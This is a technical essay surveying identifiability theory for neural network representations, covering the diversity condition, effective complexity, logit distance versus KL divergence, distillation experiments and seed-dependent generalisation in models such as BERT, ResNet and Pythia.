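Having enough outputs doesn't guarantee that their unembeddings point in enough directions. Roeder and colleagues argue that they almost surely do, because random initial vectors are linearly independent with probability one. That is a good reason to expect the condition to hold at the start of training, but training could still reduce the number of directions. Nelson and colleagues conclude that the condition is best regarded as a requirement on the model, since the data only need to contain enough different outputs to make it possible.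 It is easy to check by computing the rank of the unembedding differences from a network's weights.

The 2026 version of the theorem by Nielsen and colleagues requires the embeddings to span the space on inputs from the data distribution. If two networks make equal predictions only on such inputs, the theorem guarantees f(x) = A f′(x) only for those inputs and doesn't constrain what the networks do with unfamiliar ones.

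The ten-class classifier with 512-dimensional features fails the condition, because its unembedding differences span only nine dimensions. If we project each embedding onto the space that its network's unembedding differences span, the projections in two networks with equal predictions still differ only by an invertible linear map, assuming the ten unembeddings are in general position. But the nine coordinates of each projection only re-encode the relative probabilities of the ten classes.

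The free directions can matter in practice even though no probability depends on them. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) considers models that feed their internal vectors back into themselves, for example to reason in continuous vectors instead of words. The internal vectors of a perfect next-token predictor can have arbitrary values in directions that its unembeddings don't use. A low prediction loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the model behaves well when it continues from its own internal vectors.

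### What if the widths differ?

The proof also assumed that both networks have the same width, which is rarely true of models from different developers. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) removed both this assumption and the diversity condition.

Their central quantity is the effective complexity of a model, the number of dimensions that actually affect its predictions. It equals the rank of a table of the log-ratios, with a row for each input and a column for each output. Suppose a network has width three, its embeddings lie in the plane of the first and second axes, and its unembedding differences lie in the plane of the first and third axes. Every inner product between them then depends only on the first axis, so the effective complexity is one.

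Marconato and colleagues prove that two models make equal predictions if and only if they satisfy an extended form of linear equivalence. This means that their effective complexities are equal and that invertible linear maps relate the parts of their embeddings and unembeddings that affect the predictions. As before, the two maps must be paired so that every inner product stays the same. The remaining parts can differ in any way.

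We can see this by adding a third coordinate to each vector in network 1 from the worked example, so that the unembeddings are (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The third coordinate of the embedding can be anything, such as the number of letters in the input, because every unembedding multiplies it by zero. The wider network makes the same predictions as the two-dimensional networks, and all three have an effective complexity of two. Marconato and colleagues construct a similar counterexample by adding a cosine wave to a coordinate that the unembeddings multiply by zero. This makes a smooth set of embeddings wavy without changing any probability, and no linear map relates the old embeddings to the new ones.

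If a model satisfies the diversity condition, its effective complexity equals its width. Two models of different widths that both satisfy the condition therefore have different effective complexities, so they can't make exactly the same predictions. This means the exact theorem can't explain the similarity between a small language model and a large one of greater width if both satisfy the condition.

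The extended theorem still requires the models to have the same set of outputs, which excludes language models with different vocabularies, although Marconato and colleagues expect a similar result for the tokens that two vocabularies share. They also say that trained models may be unable to represent the true distribution exactly, because every finite width may be too small and because a softmax never gives any text a probability of zero.

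### Which linear properties do equivalent models share?

Researchers often find linear patterns in language models. For example, the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" may be parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". A linear probe, which is a linear function of an embedding, may also detect whether a text is in English. Marconato and colleagues ask whether a pattern found in one model must also exist in every other model that makes the same predictions.

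For parallel unembeddings, the answer comes from rewriting the pattern as a statement about probabilities. In the space that affects the predictions, the two differences are parallel exactly when there is some nonzero number β such that, for every context s,

log [p(easy | s) / p(easiest | s)] = β · log [p(lucky | s) / p(luckiest | s)]

This equation contains no vectors. If one model satisfies it, every model with equal predictions does too, so they all share the parallelism. Outside that space the vectors can differ freely, so two differences that are fully parallel in one model may not be fully parallel in another.

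Their main result concerns a property called relational linearity. Take a text s, such as "All roads lead to Rome", and follow it with a question q, such as "What is the written language?". A model represents the question linearly if the embedding of the text with the question is a linear function of the embedding of the text alone, plus a constant:

f(s + q) = Q f(s) + c, with the same Q and c for every text s

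If the diversity condition holds, an equivalent model has f(x) = A f′(x), and substituting this on both sides gives

f′(s + q) = (A⁻¹QA) f′(s) + A⁻¹c

This has the same form with a different matrix and constant. So if one model represents the question linearly, every equivalent model does too. Without the diversity condition, the result still holds if the property involves only the parts of the embeddings and unembeddings that affect predictions.

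Relational linearity also implies that a linear probe on f(s) can recover how the model would answer the question. For the question "Is the text written in English?", the probe recovers the probabilities the model would give to "yes" and "no". These are the model's answers and may be wrong. The theorem guarantees that a suitable probe exists, but how to convert a particular probe from one model to another is a separate question.

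The all-or-none result explains why a linear pattern would be widespread once it exists, but not why it exists. Marconato and colleagues point out that the theory applies equally to meaningless strings of characters, whose vectors could also happen to be parallel. To explain why patterns appear for "easy" and "easiest", we need another fact about language or how networks learn it.

They also describe an observation that the theory doesn't predict. Researchers often find parallel vectors by plotting representations with principal component analysis, which picks out the directions of greatest variance. If a model's representations varied greatly and arbitrarily in directions that don't affect its predictions, that variation would dominate the plot and hide the parallelism. Since the plots do show parallel vectors, this variation must be small in practice. Either the models satisfy the diversity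 condition and have no free directions, or something about training or architecture keeps the variation small. In the second case, networks would be more alike than their predictions require.

### The first experiments

Roeder and colleagues also used CCA to test whether real networks approach the linear relation. Their simplest test was a simulation in which every assumption of the theorem held. They placed points on a plane, divided them into 18 classes by direction, and trained one network to predict the classes. They then used that network's predictions as the ground truth, which new networks with the same architecture could represent exactly. Two new networks with two-dimensional embeddings, initialized with different random weights, reached almost the maximum CCA score after about 4,000 training steps.

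The next test used small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. Given a patch from the top half of an image, a network had to find the patch from the bottom half of the same image among patches from other images. The embeddings had 64 dimensions. Roeder and colleagues varied three things and compared pairs of independently trained networks:

- As training went on, the embeddings of the two networks became more linearly similar.
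- Networks that trained on more images ended up more similar.
- Networks with more hidden units, from 64 up to 8,192 per layer, also ended up more similar.

Finally, they used SVCCA to compare four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences, keeping between 16 and 768 directions per layer. The models were much more similar to one another at the last layer than at three earlier layers, for which the theorem gives no guarantee.

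These results fit the theorem, but only the simulation tests it directly. More data, more hidden units and longer training should bring a network's predictions closer to the optimum, and the theorem suggests that networks with more similar predictions would have more similar representations. But Roeder and colleagues didn't measure how close the predictions were, so something else that grows with scale could have caused the trends. The 2020 theorem doesn't cover the GPT-2 models, because they have different widths. If each model satisfies the diversity condition, the extended theorem implies that their predictions differ. The similarity of their representations must therefore involve approximate agreement that neither theorem describes.

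### What can still differ between networks with equal predictions?

An invertible linear map between two networks' representations preserves straight lines and midpoints. If a flat boundary separates two groups of inputs in one network, some flat boundary also separates them in the other. But the map can change much of what researchers usually look at in a network.

Individual neurons in the two networks need not match. In the worked example, the second neuron of network 1 is the sum of both neurons of network 2. If one neuron of network 2 responded to cats and the other to dogs, the second neuron of network 1 would respond to both, so it would match neither. Proving that single neurons match requires stronger assumptions, as in the work of Zhou and Klindt.

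Angles and lengths can also change. In network 2, two inputs have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are equally long and at right angles. In network 1, the same inputs have the embeddings (2, 1) and (0, 1). The first is more than twice as long as the second, and the angle between them is about 63°. A researcher who judged the similarity of inputs by the angle between their embeddings could therefore reach different conclusions from two networks that make identical predictions.

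The theorem also gives only statistical identifiability, so it doesn't connect a representation to the world. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) relates the embeddings of language models to hidden variables behind the text, but this requires a further assumption beyond the diversity condition, roughly that the text determines those variables.

Finally, the theorem applies only when two models make exactly equal predictions, and Nielsen and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that independently trained models almost never do. If the log-ratios of two networks differ by a small vector e(x), the proof gives f(x) = A f′(x) + (Lᵀ)⁻¹e(x). When L is close to singular, the last term can be large even though e(x) is small.

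## Does the guarantee survive when models are only nearly optimal?

Premise 2 of the argument is that trained networks come close to the best predictor. This supports the argument only if coming close also makes the error term (Lᵀ)⁻¹e(x) small, where e(x) is the difference between two networks' log-ratios.

In general, it doesn't. Nielsen and colleagues (2025) prove that two models can be arbitrarily close in KL divergence while their embeddings are far from linearly related. KL divergence is the relevant measure because minimizing cross-entropy loss is equivalent to minimizing the KL divergence from the true probabilities.

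### Two models that disagree only about unlikely outputs

The construction starts with a classifier whose unembeddings all have the same length. Each input's embedding is closer in direction to its own label's unembedding than to any other. To make a second model, Nielsen and colleagues permute the unembeddings among the labels. They then move each embedding, keeping its length fixed, so that it makes the same angle with its label's new unembedding as it did with the old one. Finally, they scale up the unembeddings of both models and leave the embeddings unchanged.

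Five labels on a circle are enough to see the effect:

| Label | Direction in model 1 | Direction in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0° | 0° |
| Dog | 72° | 144° |
| Horse | 144° | 288° |
| Ship | 216° | 72° |
| Truck | 288° | 216° |

Suppose the labels are equally common, every embedding has length 1 and points exactly in its label's direction, and every unembedding has length ρ. For a photograph of a cat, model 1 has a logit of ρ for cat, 0.31ρ for dog and truck, and −0.81ρ for horse and ship. In model 2, the logits are −0.81ρ for dog and truck and 0.31ρ for horse and ship.

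With ρ = 20, both models give "cat" a probability of 0.999998. Model 1 gives "dog" a probability of about 10⁻⁶, and model 2 gives it about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. The KL divergence between the models is only 0.00004, but the mean canonical correlation (the CCA score) between their embeddings is exactly zero, because no weighted sum of one model's coordinates correlates with any weighted sum of the other's.

Nielsen and colleagues simulated pairs of this kind with two-dimensional embeddings and found the same pattern:

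| Length of the unembeddings | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 6 | 0.2230 | 0.0007 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 12 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 |
| 15 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The same construction works for the training loss. If every input in a dataset has a single correct label, the cross-entropy of both models falls towards zero as the unembeddings grow, but their embeddings remain as unrelated as they were at the start.

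In the proof, if both models give every input its own embedding, one of the two embedding functions must be discontinuous, but neural networks normally compute continuous functions. The discontinuity occurs where two classes meet. If the data leave gaps between the classes, a continuous function can still map each class to its new location, so continuity alone doesn't rule out the problem.

### Why do unlikely outputs shape the representation?

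The KL divergence between the predictions p and p′ for one input is

KL(p ‖ p′) = Σ p(y) · log [p(y) / p′(y)]

This sum weights each log-ratio by p(y). In the example, the two models' probabilities for "dog" differ by a factor of five billion, so the log-ratio is about 22. But model 1 gives "dog" a probability of one in a million, so this term adds only about 0.00002 to the divergence.

The formula for the embedding, f(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹r(x), does not weight outputs by their probability, so an output with probability 10⁻¹⁶ affects the log-ratios in r(x) as directly as one with probability ½. The geometry of the embeddings therefore depends on small probabilities that hardly affect the loss.

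Suppose a language model has 768-dimensional embeddings, and a certain context has 20 plausible next tokens. A low KL divergence keeps the 19 log-ratios among those tokens close to their true values. That leaves 749 dimensions of the context's embedding that depend on the logits of implausible tokens. For a photograph with one obvious label, the loss only requires the correct label's logit to be much larger than the others, and doesn't determine any of the log-ratios.

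Nielsen and colleagues suggest that this situation is common. An image classifier may be confident that a picture shows a cat or a dog and give "spaceship" and "chair" almost no probability. Similarly, a text often has only a few plausible continuations.

### Do trained classifiers rearrange their classes?

To look for this effect in real networks, Nielsen and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 image classifier with two-dimensional embeddings on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, using ten different seeds. Images of the same class formed a cluster in every run, but the arrangement of the clusters varied. In all ten runs, cats were next to dogs and automobiles were next to trucks. Airplanes were next to birds in five runs, but in four others frogs lay between them.

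Their explanation is that some classes look so alike that moving them apart would worsen the predictions, while the other classes can go in several equally good places. This seems plausible. If a blurred photograph could show either a cat or a dog, the model has to give both labels substantial probability, so the loss constrains their relative position. Few photographs could show either a frog or an airplane, so the loss constrains the relative position of those two labels less.

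In one pair of runs, the two networks had nearly equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55. The truck cluster lay between the automobile and ship clusters in the first network and between the automobile and horse clusters in the second.

However, this pair doesn't test what happens when predictions are nearly equal. The KL divergence between the two networks was about 1.1 in each direction, which is large given that guessing uniformly among the ten classes gives a loss of 2.3. Two networks can have the same loss and make different predictions, for example by making mistakes on different images. The experiment therefore shows that equally good classifiers can arrange their classes differently, and the constructed models show that models with nearly identical predictions can too.

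The two-dimensional embeddings also make rearrangement more likely. Each class has only two neighbours around a circle, so if several classes are similar to it, only two of them can sit next to it, and which two may vary between seeds. With hundreds of dimensions, a class can be close to many others at once, so different seeds may be less likely to produce different arrangements.

### Which kind of closeness is enough?

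KL divergence fails because it gives unlikely outputs too little weight. In the same 2025 paper, Nielsen and colleagues define another measure, the log-likelihood variance distance, that weights all outputs equally. They divide each model's log-probabilities by a measure of their typical spread and subtract one model's values from the other's. For each output, they then measure how much this difference varies across inputs, and they take the largest result. They also repeat the calculation with the roles of inputs and outputs swapped.

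They prove that if this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the two models' representations is at most 2dε, where d is the width of the representation. The dissimilarity runs from 0 to 1 and is zero for linearly equivalent models. In the simulated pairs, the new distance stayed at about 1.32 while the KL divergence fell almost to zero, so the new distance reflected the difference between the representations and the KL divergence did not.

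The guarantee is weak, though, because it is informative only if ε is below 1/(2d), which is 0.25 for two dimensions and 0.00065 for 768. The CIFAR-10 pair had a distance of about 1.55, well above both thresholds. The bound also seems looser than necessary. When Nielsen and colleagues added noise to a model's embeddings until the distance reached 0.25, the dissimilarity was still below 0.1, although the theorem allows values up to 1.

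They also used the new distance to study network width. They trained small classifiers to sort points in a plane into 4, 6, 10 or 18 classes by direction, with 20 seeds for each setting, and kept the networks that were more than 90% accurate. The layers had between 16 and 256 neurons, but the final representation always had two dimensions. Wider networks made predictions that were closer to each other under the new distance and had more similar representations, and both quantities varied less from pair to pair. The trend appeared even among pairs too far apart for the theorem to cover.

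This supports a stronger form of premise 2, in which larger networks agree about unlikely outputs as well as likely ones. But the theorem doesn't explain why width would have this effect. Low loss can't be the whole reason, because the constructed models have low loss too.

### The logit distance

In 2026 Nielsen and colleagues replaced this measure with a simpler one. For each input, subtract the average logit from all the logits, so that they sum to zero. If u and u′ are the centred logits of two models, the logit distance D between them satisfies

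D² = average over inputs of Σ [u(y) − u′(y)]²

The sum runs over all outputs without weighting them by probability. In the five-label example D² is 5ρ², so the logit distance grows as the KL divergence shrinks. But D² is always at least twice the KL divergence, so a small logit distance guarantees that the models' predictions are also similar as measured by KL divergence.

It also guarantees similar representations. Let c₁, c₂, … be the canonical correlations between the two models' embeddings, from the highest to the lowest, and let μ₁, μ₂, … be the variances of the first model's logits along their main directions, from the largest to the smallest. Then

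(1 − c₁²)μ₁ + (1 − c₂²)μ₂ + … ≤ D²

For example, suppose the representation has two dimensions, the variances are 100 and 1, and D² is 2. The bound then guarantees that the first canonical correlation is at least 0.99, so the two models share one direction almost perfectly, but it allows the second correlation to be zero.

The diversity condition therefore becomes a matter of degree. In the exact theorem, the vectors either span the space or they don't. Here, the guarantee is weak for directions that contribute little to the logits. For the mean of all d correlations to be close to 1, D² has to be small compared with d times the smallest variance.

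Unlike the exact theorem, this inequality can relate a small language model to a wider one, provided both satisfy the diversity condition and have the same vocabulary. It treats the correlations for the wider model's extra directions as zero, so the two models can be close only if the logits vary little along those directions. The theory can therefore apply to the approximate agreement that Roeder and colleagues found among GPT-2 models of different sizes.

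Canonical correlations ignore the pairing between embeddings and unembeddings, so Nielsen and colleagues also define a stricter measure. It computes the matrix A from the unembeddings, as in the exact theorem, and measures the average gap between f(x) and A f′(x). It repeats this for every possible pivot and every set of d other outputs. If K is the number of outputs, they prove that

dissimilarity ≤ √(2d / (K − 1)) · D / σ

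where σ is the smallest singular value of any of the matrices L. A singular value measures how much a matrix stretches vectors in a particular direction, so a small σ means that some set of unembedding differences nearly fails to span the space.

This condition is restrictive for large vocabularies. If two tokens have almost the same unembedding, any matrix A that includes both has two nearly equal columns, and σ is close to zero. The inequality then guarantees almost nothing, even if other choices of tokens would give an A with a larger σ.

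### Can a very small KL divergence make up for this?

The constructed models achieve a low KL divergence by making some probabilities extremely small. If we forbid this, KL divergence does control the logit distance. Nielsen and colleagues prove that if both models give every output a probability of at least τ for every input, with τ below ⅓, then

D² ≤ (4 log(τ)² / τ) · KL

So if τ stays fixed while the KL divergence goes to zero, the representations must become linearly related. This does not apply to the constructed pairs, because their smallest probability shrinks along with the divergence.

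The difficulty is that the factor is very large. A language model with 50,000 tokens can't give every token a probability above 1/50,000, so τ is at most 1/50,000 and the factor is at least about 23 million. The factor is that small only if the model gives every token the same probability in every context, which would make it useless for prediction.

If the lowest probability any token ever receives is instead one in a billion, the factor is about 1.7 trillion. Guaranteeing an average squared error of at most 1 per logit (a D² of at most 50,000) would then require a KL divergence below 0.00000003. A divergence of 0.01 is more than 300,000 times too large.

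A better proof wouldn't improve the bound much. Suppose there are two outputs, and one model gives the first a probability of 2τ while the other gives it τ. The log-probabilities differ by 0.69 however small τ is, but the KL divergence is at most 1.4τ. The factor in the bound must therefore grow at least in proportion to 1/τ, and Nielsen and colleagues show that a symmetric version of the divergence has the same problem. Real pairs of models may do much better than this worst case, but their low KL divergence alone wouldn't explain why.

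### What happens when one network imitates another?

Distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher network's predictions, directly tests this. It is a favourable case for the identifiability argument because the teacher's probabilities are the unique best predictions, and a student with the same architecture can match them exactly. If low KL divergence between the two networks' predictions were enough in practice, a well-trained student would learn the teacher's representation up to a linear map.

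Nielsen and colleagues trained some students to minimise the KL divergence from the teacher and others to minimise the squared logit distance. A further group minimised the sum of absolute differences between logits, which can make training more stable. They used three datasets:

- The synthetic dataset has two-dimensional inputs, seven classes and two-dimensional representations.
- CIFAR-100 has photographs of 100 classes. The representations had 50 dimensions, and the students and teachers were ResNets of different sizes.
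- SUB has generated images of 33 classes of bird, each with one of 33 annotated attributes, such as the colour of the crest. The representations had ten dimensions, and the teachers learned both the classes and the attributes.

For each dataset they trained five teachers and five students of each kind per teacher. The table compares the students that minimised KL divergence with those that minimised squared logit distance:

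| Dataset and training loss | Class accuracy | Dissimilarity to teacher | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, KL | 99.9% | 49.5 | 0.58 |
| Synthetic, logit | 99.9% | 0.20 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100, KL | 48.0% | 87.6 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-100, logit | 49.3% | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| SUB, KL | 93% | 3,100 | 0.42 |
| SUB, logit | 92% | 1.6 | 0.99 |

The dissimilarity depends on the scale of the teacher's embeddings, so its values can be compared only within a dataset. Matching the logits made the representations much more similar on all three datasets, although accuracy hardly changed.

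On SUB, the researchers also trained linear probes to read the bird's attribute from the embeddings. The probes were 92% accurate on the teachers but only 6% accurate on the KL students, where guessing would give 3%. They reached 72% on the students that minimised squared logit distance and 75% on those that minimised absolute differences. The KL students classified birds slightly better than their teachers did, so you couldn't tell from their classification accuracy that the attributes had become almost unreadable. Widening the KL students' representations from two dimensions to ten didn't solve this problem.

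A theorem in the same paper explains why matching logits preserves such concepts. Suppose a linear probe on the teacher's embedding gives exactly the right probabilities for a concept. Then some linear probe on the student's embedding has an expected KL divergence of at most ½‖M‖²D² from those probabilities. The matrix M contains the coefficients that express the teacher probe's weights as combinations of the teacher's unembeddings, and ‖M‖ is the largest factor by which M can stretch a vector. The guarantee is therefore weaker for concepts that need large coefficients.

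These experiments don't isolate the effect of low KL divergence as cleanly as the constructed models do. On the synthetic data and SUB, the logit-trained students were closer to their teachers, even in KL divergence, than the students trained to minimise it. The KL-trained students had therefore not reached the optimum of their own loss, and longer or better training might have made them more similar to their teachers. The results do show that ordinary training to minimise KL divergence can produce a student whose predictions look excellent but whose linear structure differs greatly from its teacher's.

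The KL students were still somewhat similar to their teachers. The CIFAR-100 students reached a mean canonical correlation of 0.52, while unrelated embeddings would score below 0.1 with 50 dimensions and thousands of test images. Nielsen and colleagues haven't tested language models, which fit the theory better because they have far more outputs than dimensions. They add that a teacher's logits for unlikely outputs may be mostly noise, which a student copies when it matches every logit.

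### What does a low loss guarantee?

Two models with nearly optimal loss are guaranteed to agree roughly about which outputs are likely. If each model's expected loss is within ε of the lowest possible value, Pinsker's inequality implies that the total variation distance between their predictions is at most √(2ε) on average. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two models give to any set of outputs. For ε = 0.01, the bound is about 0.14.

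Two models can agree in this way and still differ widely in the log-ratios of unlikely outputs, which the linear relation depends on. For photographs with one correct label each, no loss is low enough to rule this out, because many different arrangements of the classes can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. For text, where many continuations are possible, a low enough loss would rule it out if the models' probabilities never fell below a fixed minimum. But the theorem would then apply only at a loss far closer to the optimum than training is likely to reach.

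The simplest repair is to replace premise 2 with a stronger one: trained networks are close in logit distance, and their logits vary substantially in every direction of the representation. Researchers can check both conditions for any two models with the same outputs, since both quantities are easy to estimate from the logits. If a pair meets them, the inequality for canonical correlations applies without assuming low loss. But the cross-entropy loss doesn't explain why a pair would meet them.

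Another way to repair the guarantee is to restrict which functions the networks can compute. The theorems so far let the embedding be almost any function of the input, so its values in the 749 loosely constrained dimensions can be set separately for each context. Real networks are smoother, in that similar contexts usually have similar embeddings. If a token is implausible in one context but plausible in many similar ones, the embeddings of those similar contexts could help constrain the embedding of the first. One way to make smoothness precise is to limit how much a network can stretch or compress distances, as Nelson and colleagues do for intermediate layers.

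Training may also favour some arrangements over others. Nielsen and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that researchers have observed linearly similar representations in networks trained with cross-entropy, despite the weak guarantee, and suggest that the early phase of training may contribute. If so, the uniqueness of the best predictor explains only part of the similarity, and the rest comes from whatever makes different runs give similar logits to outputs that almost never occur.

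## If representations are determined, why do different seeds generalise differently?

Besides outputs that almost never occur, inputs that rarely or never occur in training also raise a difficulty. If training fixed a network's final representation up to a linear map, and the unembeddings compensated for that map, two networks that differ only in their seeds would give the same answer to every input. But two such networks can score equally well on a standard test and then behave differently on new kinds of input, because one has learned the rule its developers intended and the other a shortcut. Networks that follow different rules can't have equivalent representations, so training doesn't seem to determine the representation after all.

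### How much can the seed change?

In the best-known demonstration, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen started with one copy of BERT, a language model trained on general text. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) 100 separate times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of the small output classifier.

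They then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which simple shortcuts fail. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks whether the two sentences contain the same words will wrongly predict that the first implies the second. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| Test | Worst of 100 models | Best of 100 models |
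|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6% | 84.8% |
| HANS, shared words but no implication | 5% | 55% |
| The part of these with subject and object swapped | 0% | 66.2% |
| The part of these with prepositional phrases | 4% | 76% |

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) averaged the weights of pairs of these models in varying proportions and measured the MNLI loss of each mixture. The loss stayed low for every mixture when both models did well on HANS or both did badly, but it rose in between when one did well and the other badly. The models fell into two groups, one sensitive to syntax and one that treated a sentence as an unordered collection of words. In a similar experiment on paraphrases, models near the boundary between groups sometimes drifted across it, but those well inside a group moved further into it as training went on. Longer training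 alone would therefore probably not make all the models alike.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. The failures of these predictors vary from seed to seed. In the more familiar case, a misleading clue, such as the ink that surgeons draw around suspicious skin lesions, helps predict the label in the training data. The best predictor then uses the ink, so all well-trained networks should fail in the same way.

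"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" reports results for 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, trained with different random seeds. Their accuracy on ImageNet had a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points, but on heavily pixelated versions of the images it was 2.4 points. The paper also compares retrained copies of a classifier that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. Two of the copies gave almost equally reliable probabilities for the four types of camera in the training data, but their reliability differed clearly on a fifth type that was not in that data.

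The most extreme recent figures concern robustness. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten handwritten-digit classifiers with different seeds, and their accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. For 100 images per network, they ran a program that tries to prove that no pixel changes below a certain size can alter the classification. At one size, it succeeded for 54.3% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points between seeds. For classifiers that look for frost in images of Mars, the standard deviation was 0.198 points for accuracy and up to 11.8 points for certified robustness. Some of this spread may arise because some networks are harder to analyse, not because they behave differently. The program had five minutes per image, and a failed proof doesn't mean that a small change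 can alter the classification.

Language models trained from scratch look more stable. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released ten seeds of the Pythia language model at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters (adjustable weights). Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was consistent across seeds, except in two runs at the largest size where training became unstable. But two models with the same score often got different questions right. Answers to individual questions agreed only moderately across seeds, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

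### Why does the theorem allow this?

The theorem relates the embeddings of two networks only on inputs where their predictions agree. Marconato and colleagues state their version for models that agree on every possible sequence of tokens. But the training objective averages only over sequences that the data distribution produces, so a network's predictions for other sequences don't affect the loss.

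Take a classifier that distinguishes cows from camels. Let s be 1 if the animal has the shape of a cow and −1 if it has the shape of a camel, and let b be 1 for a grassy background and −1 for sand. In the training photographs cows always stand on grass and camels on sand, so s = b. Suppose also that annotators mislabel about 12% of the photographs at random. The best predictor then gives the correct animal a probability of about 88%, which corresponds to a logit of 2 or −2 for "cow" if the logit for "camel" is zero. Three networks with one-dimensional representations all achieve this:

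| Network | Embedding | Unembedding of "cow" | Logit of "cow" | Probability of "cow" for a cow on sand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, uses shape | s | 2 | 2s | 88% |
| 2, uses background | 2b | 1 | 2b | 12% |
| 3, uses the average | (s + b)/2 | 2 | s + b | 50% |

All three networks satisfy the diversity condition and make identical predictions on the training distribution. As the theorem requires, network 1's embedding is half of network 2's and equal to network 3's. A linear map fitted on some photographs would work perfectly on others of the same kind.

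Network 2's embedding of a cow on sand is −2, so the map predicts −1 for network 1, but the true value is 1. If new photographs combine animals and backgrounds at random, even a newly fitted linear map from network 2 explains none of the variance in network 1, and one from network 3 explains half.

Refitting the map on the new photographs can also hide the problem. Suppose every cow in them stands on sand and every camel on grass. Then b = −s, so network 1's embedding is −½ times network 2's. CCA gives a perfect score, although the two networks now give opposite answers. To detect this, researchers need to fit the map on the training distribution and apply it unchanged to the new inputs.

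The problem also occurs outside neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues simulated an epidemic with a standard model in which β is the rate of transmission and D is how long people stay infectious. Early in the epidemic, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early data can determine only this difference. That is enough to predict early infections well, but it barely constrains the peak. For example, β = 0.5 with D = 10 and β = 1.4 with D = 1 both give a rate of 0.4, but at the peak about 48% of the population is infected at once in the first case and about 5% in the second.

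In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) set up a case like the cows and camels by training 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. The networks could classify them by a counting rule (the string has equally many opening and closing parentheses) or a nesting rule (the counts are equal and every closing parenthesis matches an earlier opening one). Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, and all the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on such strings.

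The researchers then tested strings with equal numbers of both symbols in the wrong order. One cluster of networks accepted nearly all of them, as the counting rule requires, and another rejected most of them, as the nesting rule requires. A third, small cluster judged a string by its first symbol. One-layer networks never learned the nesting rule. With two or three layers, the outcome depended on the seed and on settings such as weight decay.

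Attention patterns on ordinary strings, where the two rules agree, helped to predict which rule a network would follow on the new ones. So the networks differed internally even on inputs where they gave the same answers. This doesn't contradict the theorem either, because the theorem doesn't constrain earlier layers, and with two possible outputs it constrains only one direction of the final representation. Likewise, MNLI has three labels, so even if the BERT models agreed on it perfectly, the theorem would constrain only two of the 768 dimensions of their final representation.

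### Can language models with the same loss have different abilities?

For language models, the diversity condition is less of an obstacle, but the limit on inputs remains. An earlier position paper, *Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization* (Reizinger et al., 2024), gives three separate arguments that a low test loss can't explain some of these models' most useful abilities.

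Their first argument uses prompts that cannot occur in the training data. They trained a transformer on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as "aabb". No such string begins with "abaa", so the loss does not depend on how the model continues this prompt. The prompt already breaks the rule that all a's come before the b's, but the model can still follow the other rule by making the numbers of a's and b's equal. It did so for 43.7% of such prompts, averaged over 20 seeds, compared with none before training. Two other models, one given additional training that encouraged this behaviour and the other given training that discouraged it, reached the same test loss but followed the rule at very different rates.

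Prompts that are merely rare cause a similar problem. Many language models can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. Reizinger and colleagues take a theoretical model that provably has this ability and change its preferred answer only on prompts made of such examples. These prompts become less probable as they get longer, so the KL divergence between the original and altered models can be made as small as we like. If the prompts make up one sequence in a million and the change lowers the log-probability of each by 5 units, the divergence is only 0.000005, even though the altered model has lost the ability on those prompts.

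This proves that a low loss doesn't guarantee in-context learning, but it doesn't show that training would ever produce the altered model. That model behaves normally except on a special class of prompts, and a network that computes similar outputs for similar inputs may be unable to do this.

The third argument is that two models can compute the same function with different weights, so fine-tuning may change them in different ways. This is consistent with the identifiability argument, which doesn't require the weights to be unique. But it means that two models with linearly equivalent representations can stop being equivalent after fine-tuning on the same new data.

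### Would broader training data solve the problem?

McCoy and colleagues suggest two remedies: training data that cover more linguistic phenomena, and models with stronger built-in preferences among solutions. Broader data enlarge the support, and Reizinger and colleagues agree that a language model's predictions are identifiable if every sequence has a positive probability. In the example, adding just one type of photograph, cows on sand, means that networks 2 and 3 are no longer optimal and only network 1's predictions remain.

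In practice, an input needs to be reasonably common, not just possible, before the data determine what networks do with it. If one photograph in 1,000 shows an animal on the wrong background, network 2's expected loss is only 0.0015 above the minimum, and network 3's only 0.0003. Training may not reliably remove such a small excess, particularly if the background is easier to learn than the shape. If one photograph in ten shows the wrong background, network 2's excess is 0.15, which training is much more likely to remove.

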